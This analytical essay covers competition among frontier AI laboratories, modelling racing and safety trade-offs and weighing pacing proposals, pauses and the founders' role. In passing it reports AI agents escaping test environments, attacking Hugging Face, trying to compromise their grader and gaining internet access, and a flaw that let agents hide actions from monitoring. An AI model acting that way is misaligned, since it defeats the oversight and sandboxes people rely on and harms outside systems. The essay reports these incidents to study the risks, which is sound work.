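Progress took years of visible work by large companies, and several of them kept pace with one another. This is evidence against the idea that a small team would find the missing insight and leave everyone behind. Slow progress could still have let one company use its profits and data to pull far ahead, but none has done so.

AI has begun to help with AI research, but this has not opened a gap between the leading laboratories. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later central estimate as a rate of progress roughly twice that of March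 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. If Anthropic did double its pace, OpenAI must have sped up as well, because their best public models were level in November.

The automation is still patchy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months, which is a large share but suggests they would not give up half.

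Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. This is a good objection to extrapolating from benchmarks, which tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark. It is weaker evidence of a general slowdown, since the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October. Even at that rate, they failed too often to be left unsupervised.

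Judgement may be harder to automate than programming. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, included open-ended work as well as coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. A laboratory that can automate its programming but not its choice of what to study will still depend on people, who can change jobs.

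Others think the field is close only because the feedback loop has barely started. Early strategists expected one project to pull ahead after the crossover, which no laboratory has clearly reached. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this because of the redactions. Pachocki, who knows OpenAI's unreleased models, thinks AI could start a rapid series of basic advances in training "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He attributes OpenAI's progress in 2026 mainly to earlier research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

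For automation to produce one winner, it would have to speed up the leader more than its rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is two months ahead and its private AI doubles its pace, while a rival's weaker model speeds it up by a factor of 1.5. After six months, the leader has made 12 months of progress at the old rate and the rival nine, so the lead has grown from two months to five. If both companies' AI systems were equally good at research, the lead would stay at two months.

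The leader can affect which of these happens. If it sells its best model, rivals can use that model in their own research wherever its terms and safeguards allow. If it keeps the model back, it gives up revenue but keeps the speed advantage. A pause in public releases could therefore widen the gap between laboratories if research continued inside, even if the company paused for safety reasons. Computing power works against a wider gap, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on and to test their ideas, and the leading companies all have many.

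The record so far is strong evidence against a small project winning before anyone notices, but only moderate evidence against one of today's largest companies pulling away later. The leaders have stayed level through the early part of the acceleration, but the rest has not happened yet. A late winner would also be a poor substitute for the careful project that early strategists wanted, because it would be whichever company happened to be ahead when progress became fast enough for a leader to pull away.

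## Whether one more careful laboratory makes a race safer

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should build AGI, but they tried to build it themselves for much the same reason. They thought other people would build it anyway, so it was better for careful people to be in front. Altman told Musk in 2015 that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the idea behind Anthropic was that a company that built AI carefully could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist."

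The founders could be as careful as they believed and still be wrong about that comparison. A careful laboratory makes the world safer if it wins in place of a careless one or if others copy its precautions, but more dangerous if it has an accident or if its rivals take more risks to stay ahead.

### N+1 projects

In an early LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that a group setting out to build a singleton, even with the best intentions, leaves the world with N+1 AGI projects instead of N, and that each of them might cause a catastrophe by almost succeeding. The commenter wanted the group to build deliberately limited tools that would make the other projects less likely to go wrong. Another commenter replied that the group adds less danger as N grows, while its contribution to safety stays constant or increases if its work also helps whichever project wins.

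The reply is right that a tenth project adds less danger than a second one. But the group's chance of winning also shrinks as the number of projects grows, so in a crowded field nearly all the benefit has to come from helping the others. A group may be able to do that without building AGI, as the first commenter suggested.

The reply also assumes that the other projects don't react. Suppose, with invented figures, that four projects are equally likely to win, and that each would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it won. A fifth, equally likely to win, joins them with a risk of only 10 per cent. If nobody reacts, the overall risk falls from 30 to 26 per cent. But if the newcomer makes the others hurry, raising each one's risk to 35 per cent, the overall risk returns to 30 per cent.

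With a single incumbent, the same newcomer would cut the risk from 30 to 20 per cent, and the incumbent's own risk would have to reach 50 per cent to cancel the gain. So a careful newcomer can do more good when there are fewer competitors. But a company that had no competitors would probably also react most strongly to the arrival of one.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how far competition would push teams to skimp on safety in a very simple race. Like many early strategists, they assumed that the first AI would be powerful enough to be decisive.

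Each of n teams has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a mediocre team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

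A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Enmity, e, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team can see the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

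- It can stay behind, which gives it an expected s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it almost s − Δ.

The runner-up stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. If the leader takes more precautions than that, it loses its place, so its safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

For example, let e be 0.5 and the lead 0.1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.3 by staying behind and nearly 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader would then drop some precautions to get back in front, and the runner-up would drop more. This continues until the leader's safety falls to 0.2, where the runner-up gets 0.1 either way and the leader still wins, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

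Extra teams make this worse because they tend to shorten the lead, which averages μ/(n + 1). The table uses μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Teams | Average lead | Leader's safety at that lead | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 82% |

The last column covers every possible lead, not only the average one. With two teams, the figure is higher than the 33 per cent one might expect from the average lead, because a lead of 0.5 already makes the leader completely safe and longer leads can't make up for very short ones. None of these figures is a forecast, since nobody knows the real values of μ and e.

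Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised by how much depended on what the teams knew. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for the same μ and e:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race gains only a small chance of winning by cutting a few precautions, and it takes on extra risk in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that can see a rival just ahead has much more to gain from cutting them. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to complete ignorance of their position, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would work. By 2026, anyone could look up how the leading public models compared, although the laboratories'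 unreleased models were still mostly secret.

In most cases, fewer teams are safer, and the paper recommends encouraging groups to merge. But extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that situation, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

### Where a careful laboratory fits in

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. If we extend their model to let enmity differ between teams, which their paper does not do, the leader's safety is limited by the runner-up's enmity rather than its own. If the runner-up is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, as before. If the runner-up's enmity is only 0.1, the leader can take every precaution. A careful runner-up that cares little who wins therefore puts less pressure on the leader than a hostile one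 in the same position.

But founding a friendly laboratory doesn't remove the hostile ones. With several rivals, the leader's safety is the smallest value of Δ/e among them. A third team that is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8 limits the leader's safety to 0.25, however friendly the second team is. A newcomer adds another value, which can lower the minimum but never raise it. In this model, a friendly newcomer makes the leader safer only if it weakens a hostile rival, for instance by hiring its best people.

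A careful laboratory's good character makes no difference once it takes the lead, because its precautions depend on how long its lead is and how much its rivals would hate losing to it. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it, which was in effect a promise not to mind losing to some rivals very much when it mattered most.

Laboratories founded out of distrust are unlikely to start with low enmity (e). A founder who thinks a competitor is careless is worried about the competitor's level of safety (s). But OpenAI's founders also feared that Hassabis would use a perfectly functioning AGI to become a dictator, which is a reason for high enmity. In the model, that fear makes the race more dangerous even if everyone wants to avoid a disaster.

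The model leaves out a lot that might help the founders' case. In it, no team can publish safety research that its rivals use, so precautions only slow a team down, and nobody can pass a law. The model also assumes a single race with one prize, whereas the laboratories of 2026 compete again with each new AI system, and one that falls behind has a fair chance of catching up within months. This should make them less willing to take risks, at least until they think the final round has begun.

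It also leaves out things that count against them. Capabilities are fixed at the start, so a new team can't attract more money to the field or speed up the race. And every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, whereas a real laboratory may wrongly think it is careful.

Even in this harsh model, an agreement would help everyone. In the example with a lead of 0.1, suppose both teams agree to let the leader win with full precautions. The leader's expected result rises from 0.2 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.1 to 0.5. But a runner-up that broke the agreement could take the lead and get almost 0.9, so the agreement is safe only if the leader can check what the runner-up is doing and respond in time.

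### Which precautions spread

Anthropic's main answer is the "Race to the Top", its theory that competitors copy good practices. Some evidence supports it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Governments were also asking for policies like these, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause.

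The companies found it harder to keep the commitments that could slow them down. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Both companies continued to test their systems and publish thresholds, but neither would promise to hold back regardless of what the others did.

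Risk reports have spread too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says he has learned a good deal from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports, and sometimes Google's, because they often contain facts that embarrass the company. He doubts that a law requiring such reports would achieve as much, since xAI or Meta could follow its wording without providing the substance. Anthropic has written a framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it.

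The fastest case of copying began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators enough access to check whether it kept its safety promises. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He made the pledge within a day and without negotiation.

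Giving outside testers access to a laboratory can be valuable. In October the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on their pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

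But thezvi wrote in December that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised. He attributed this more to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property than to bad faith. This problem fits the 2013 model rather well. Rivals need to know that a laboratory is keeping its safeguards, but it would be better if they didn't learn how capable its models are. An evaluator with an employee's access learns about both, so the laboratory has to trust the evaluator to share only what it learns about the safeguards.

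The practice weakened further as it spread to the rest of the industry. On 29 September the heads or senior representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Each company was to monitor its models, have an internal team verify the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, noted that the accord was 308 words long, used "should" throughout, set no deadlines or penalties and named no auditors. The commentary argued that the signatories already did everything on the list and had publicly called for more. It also suggested that they were writing the rules for a future law that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

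Anthropic's example has therefore had an effect, but mostly on practices that slow a company only a little. thezvi objects that Anthropic also pulls its competitors along in the race to superintelligence. He thinks the safety practices at the "top" are still far too weak, and that if so, "running both races like this is not a great deal." Amodei's view that the leader has the most influence partly answers this objection, but he also says other companies have some influence, so a careful laboratory in second or third place could raise standards while doing less to speed everyone up.

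### The calls to slow down together

In 2026 many people inside the laboratories said publicly that no company could escape the race on its own. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

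The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. Their reasoning resembled that of *Racing to the Precipice*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people time they badly needed, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

The signatories agreed on much less than one might assume from the number of names. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to another company, wanted the laboratories to design the tools themselves before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take.

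In his September essay, Amodei went further and said that companies should slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

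He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compared studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But current models could teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair reason to slow down later rather than earlier, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which spent the intervening years catching up with OpenAI.

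Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

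In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but didn't think Amodei should decide what to do about it. Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would suit it well, because every company would keep its place. Amodei more or less acknowledged this when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." His interest explains why its competitors would want somebody else to set the terms, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong, since any agreement that the leading company would accept has to leave it fairly well off.

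American law is another obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an agreement between competitors to slow development could count as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act. If a court decided that restricting output was the agreement's sole purpose, the companies' reasons would probably not justify it. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but then none of them would have promised to slow down. Congress could create an exemption. Until it does, the legally easy option is for each company to slow down alone, which the signatories thought no company could keep up.

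Neither government seemed eager to help at first. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins," and China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook." Amodei had made China's reaction likely by combining his offer of cooperation with a call to keep advanced chips out of the country.

### What happened when a laboratory paused

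OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on the next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. It paused again around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

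OpenAI achieved a lot in a pause of less than two weeks. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. OpenAI fixed what it had found and resumed training on 1 October.

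On 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. A company can't prepare a release that quickly, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was taking advantage of the pause. But Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI either, although Amodei had called for a slower pace ten days earlier. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, later said that the pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI had paused without knowing what standards its rivals were keeping.

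Anthropic's delay followed in November. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following them. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay.

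Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all released new flagship models that month. By then, a rival that read Anthropic's share prospectus carefully could have known about the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors.

Tech Trenches' more serious complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin, and that Anthropic alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough. The writer still believed that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The commentary also notes that a major index added Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise in the share price after the announcement is therefore weak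 evidence that investors thought the delay harmless.

The pauses suggest that a leading laboratory can stop for a week or two without losing its place. OpenAI lost 11 days in September and was level with Anthropic in November. This counts against the more extreme version of the founding argument, in which a careful laboratory that stops at all lets a careless one win the race. It is weaker evidence about a six-month pause. When OpenAI led early in the year, its lead was only about seven to twelve weeks, so a six-week delay in finishing a model would have used up at least half of it.

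### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic also adopted a rule in November. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts. It can still use its older models for any purpose. Amodei called the rule an experiment and proposed a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

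The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was appalled by how short this was. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's first essay to proposing that the driver slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He now thought 85 would have been a better figure than 50, and that the driver has to stop.

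Häggström supposed that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once it was improving itself. A delay of fourteen days for each generation would add 12 weeks. The legal proposal would add about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the danger. Both figures are generous, because they assume that the laboratory makes no progress towards the next model while it waits. Still, the comparison shows how much of Amodei's plan depends on a law, since the delay Anthropic has so far been willing to accept by itself is about a fifth of the one it thinks every laboratory should accept.

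*Racing to the Precipice* would lead us to expect this gap, which isn't necessarily hypocritical. A company willing to wait 90 days if its rivals do the same may reasonably refuse to wait while they keep working. But the gap limits what one more careful laboratory can achieve by example. Its competitors can adopt an evaluator or a risk report without falling behind, but any that copy a long delay will fall behind those that don't.

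OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards and what UA.News described as flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, but they did not offer a matching delay. OpenAI also said that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and that it would rather see many successful companies than one winner. So the two leading laboratories now agreed that somebody should restrain the race, but neither wanted a single project to replace it.

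On 3 December the companies that had signed the September accord met Trump's officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. None of these commitments concerns the speed of development. Anthropic plans to start training its next model that same month, or later if it is not satisfied with its security.

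## How much of the race the safety-motivated founders caused

People who worry about AI sometimes say that their own community started the race it feared. They may mean that there would be no race without the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, that these founders made it start sooner, or that they changed how companies compete. Any estimate of how many years sooner it started is a guess, because nobody can observe the 2010s without OpenAI. But the known dates of similar work at other companies make some guesses much more reasonable than others.

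### What fear of AI contributed to each laboratory

The table includes xAI and Safe Superintelligence because their founders had already helped to start OpenAI.

| Laboratory | Concern about AI | Money and staff from people who shared it | Grievance against an earlier laboratory | Other motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Superintelligence is coming and could be disastrous | Thiel, met through the Singularity Summit, then Tallinn and Musk | None | Scientific discovery, ambition |
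| OpenAI, 2015 | One company or person might control AGI | Musk, later Open Philanthropy | Distrust of Hassabis and Google | Ambition, large-scale engineering |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Safety research needs the most capable models | Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried; researchers from OpenAI | Distrust of Altman | Medicine, a wish to develop AI by their own values |
| xAI, 2023 | AGI might be in the wrong hands | Mainly Musk himself | Anger at OpenAI | Curiosity, profit, not wanting to be left out |
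| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Superintelligence must be safe from the start | Sutskever, but mostly ordinary investors | Dispute with Altman over safety and speed | Belief in new research ideas |

Fear of AI mattered most to DeepMind. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby traced the company's founding to a 2009 talk in which Shane Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and warned that it might be impossible to control. When a listener asked how to stop it, Legg giggled and repeated the question. Mallaby said in The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?* that when the founders needed money the next year, the people at the Singularity Summit were "the only believers you could go speak to." Hassabis wasn't entirely at home among them, and told a journalist who asked if he was a singularitarian that it felt a bit Californian.

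By 2024 a founder no longer needed such people. Safe Superintelligence raised its first billion dollars from venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, according to the encyclopedia article *Ilya Sutskever*.

The founders' other motives make it hard to say what any of them would have done without their fear of AI. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby thought this was typical of successful founders. Someone that ambitious might well have started an AI company without having heard of AI risk, but in 2010 he would have struggled to fund it.

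### How distrust produced new laboratories

From OpenAI onwards, the founders in the table distrusted whoever ran an existing laboratory and responded by starting another. Musk and Altman did not want Hassabis and Google to have AGI. Amodei and Musk later lost confidence in Altman. Sutskever disagreed with Altman about how quickly to sell AI products and how to protect the public, according to anonymous sources cited by Fortune (2023). DeepMind's founders nearly did the same during their long dispute with Google. Reid Hoffman had secretly pledged $1 billion to help them leave, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*, but they never used the pledge.

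Musk now says that Anthropic would not exist if its founders had trusted Altman. CafeF's *Elon Musk muốn kiềm chế quyền lực AI của Google*, a Vietnamese news report, points out that this is his opinion and that other accounts mention disagreements over safety, governance and commercial partners. Musk had been suing Altman for two years, so he was not a neutral judge of Altman's character.

The single-project plan makes this kind of split more likely. Employees of an ordinary company can put up with a boss they only half trust, because he can do only limited harm and they can always leave. But employees who believe that the first AGI will determine the future have a strong reason to stop their boss from building it first, even if they doubt him only slightly. The founders of a new laboratory can't easily prove that they are more trustworthy, so their own staff may eventually have the same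 doubt about them.

But technology companies split for other reasons too. In 1957 eight engineers who couldn't stand working for the physicist William Shockley left to start Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel. People who worry about an AI catastrophe also don't always start competitors. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, around the time the founders of Anthropic did, and set up a research nonprofit. Fear of AI probably made splits more frequent and gave founders a cause that attracted staff and donors, but some founders would have left anyway.

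### Musk and Altman on who sped up AI

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which at the time had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He said that Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI and taken the lead, and that these events had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

Musk's admission that the plan backfired deserves some weight, especially since he rarely admits mistakes, although the Washington Examiner reported that he had also told the public two weeks earlier that he was "clearly wrong" about Anthropic. But the admission was useful to him, because it puts him at the centre of the history of AI and he could use it to present himself as a well-meaning donor whose project had gone wrong. He still intended to appeal against the dismissal of his lawsuit, according to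 The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

Musk went on to say that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so one can be sad about it or "join the club". MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* also quotes these remarks. They excuse him for starting xAI, but they weaken what he had just said about OpenAI. If AI would have accelerated whatever anyone did, OpenAI can't have made much difference. But if OpenAI did make a difference, xAI might too, and he can't excuse starting it so easily.

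On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when respectable people hardly discussed the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Yudkowsky had publicly criticised Altman two months before, and was about to call for a worldwide halt to the development of powerful AI. TIME (2023) reports that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99 per cent. Altman was therefore telling OpenAI's best-known critic that he was himself responsible for OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, or he may have meant it as praise. DT Next notes that Altman suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Someone who thinks that faster progress is good has no reason to be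 embarrassed about causing it, or to avoid exaggerating another person's part in it.

Other sources support what Altman said about DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel in 2010, according to DT Next, while The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that he played a role in the introduction. Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI is harder to check because the main evidence is Altman's account of his own reasons. It is at least plausible, since Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom, whose book drew heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas. But "more than anyone else" can't be right, because Yudkowsky did not invent the methods that made AI work, design the chips or pay for them, and several people did each of these things.

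### Whether there would have been a race anyway

Large companies were competing over AI before OpenAI existed. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, one of them Sutskever, showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than older methods. They formed a company with no products and auctioned it that December. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind bid. DeepMind dropped out first, and Google won with $44 million. Facebook opened an AI laboratory a year later, and Baidu soon had one in Silicon Valley. Google, Microsoft and Baidu could see without a theory of superintelligence that a machine that recognised images and speech would be worth money.

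Technology companies weren't yet racing to build AGI. Most of their researchers worked on things like translation, photographs and advertising, and many scientists thought that talk of AGI was slightly disreputable. DeepMind and OpenAI changed that by hiring excellent researchers and telling them that AGI was the goal. But a language model that can write an essay can also answer customers and write programs, so companies that had only wanted better products would still have competed to build general systems once language models worked well.

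A defender of the founders can add that a market economy would eventually have produced several firms competing over such a valuable technology. Without concern about AI risk, Musk might have needed a different pitch, but the founders of those firms would probably still have given noble reasons, because people like to think well of themselves and "stop Google's monopoly" is an attractive slogan either way. This argument is convincing if the question is whether rivals would exist by, say, 2030, but it gives almost no reason to think they would have existed in 2020.

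Mallaby leans towards thinking that the race was inevitable, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of his biography of Hassabis. Part of his explanation, as UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* summarises it, is that scientists can't resist building something when they have the chance. He takes the idea from Hinton, who borrowed it from Robert Oppenheimer. When Bostrom asked Hinton why he went on with research that he expected governments to use to terrorise people, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

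This explains why somebody would build AI, but not why several companies would hurry to build it at the same time. Hinton worked on neural networks at universities for decades, at a fairly relaxed pace. A race also requires people with a lot of money who fear what will happen if somebody else finishes first.

The reviewer was not convinced that a race had to happen. He disputed the idea, which may have been Hassabis's rather than Mallaby's, that rivalry with China made it nearly impossible to stop American companies from racing each other. The reviewer pointed out that hostile countries had agreed on nuclear non-proliferation, and that in Mallaby's account, Altman and Musk started competing with DeepMind for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

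The reviewer is right about China's part in the founding of OpenAI, since Musk brought up China's ambitions in 2017, when OpenAI was already more than a year old. But the nuclear comparison supports a different conclusion, that governments can limit a race already under way. Countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, after five countries had built nuclear weapons. Mallaby uses the treaty the same way in his interview with Ferriss, where he argues for an agreement with China to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists. Avoiding the race altogether would have required Musk, Altman, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu to leave AI to DeepMind.

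Some race to build general AI would therefore very likely exist by now, or start within a few years, even if none of the safety-motivated founders had started a laboratory.

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

To estimate how much sooner the race came, it helps to ask who else was close to taking each of the main steps that led to ChatGPT.

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. They wanted faster and better machine translation, and Facebook researchers had published a different fast design for translation a month earlier. Concern about AI risk played no visible part in this work. Hidden Forces notes that Hassabis was at first sceptical of both language models and the transformer.

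OpenAI's first GPT followed in June 2018. Radford and his colleagues trained a transformer to predict text and then adapted it to particular tasks. Earlier that year, other researchers, including a group at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had published the same general idea using older kinds of neural network. Google released its own transformer version, BERT, that October, so OpenAI was ahead by a few months at most.

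OpenAI then made a bigger model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and came out in February 2019. Within a year Nvidia had trained a language model with about 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. These companies had the hardware and some reason to use it, but they had also seen GPT-2. Nvidia's model was a larger version of OpenAI's design, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by then. Without GPT-2 they might have taken another six to eighteen months to build models this large, but this range is a guess.

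The idea of scaling laws wasn't unique to OpenAI either. In December 2017 researchers at Baidu reported that neural networks' errors fell predictably as training data grew, in translation, speech, images and language. Their work didn't depend on anyone being afraid of AI. OpenAI's scaling laws of January 2020 were more useful to a company planning a huge model, though, because they also covered computing power and the number of parameters.

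OpenAI would have been hardest to replace at the next step, GPT-3. In May 2020 that model had about ten times as many parameters as Microsoft's largest language model. Google had the researchers and chips to build something similar, but OpenAI did it first. DeepMind underestimated scaling in about 2019, according to *Book review*, and Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering. Hassabis spread DeepMind's research over every promising approach, and Unsupervised Learning gives this as the reason DeepMind missed ChatGPT. OpenAI was smaller, and its leaders were willing to commit most of their resources to one method.

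The largest published language model grew roughly tenfold in the year after GPT-2. If Microsoft and the other laboratories had continued at that rate from February 2020, they would have reached the size of GPT-3 about a year later, nine months after OpenAI did. At a threefold increase each year, they would have reached it in about March 2022, 22 months after OpenAI. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of what a model can do, and some of the earlier growth was a response to OpenAI, so one to three years is a better guess at the delay than nine to 22 months.

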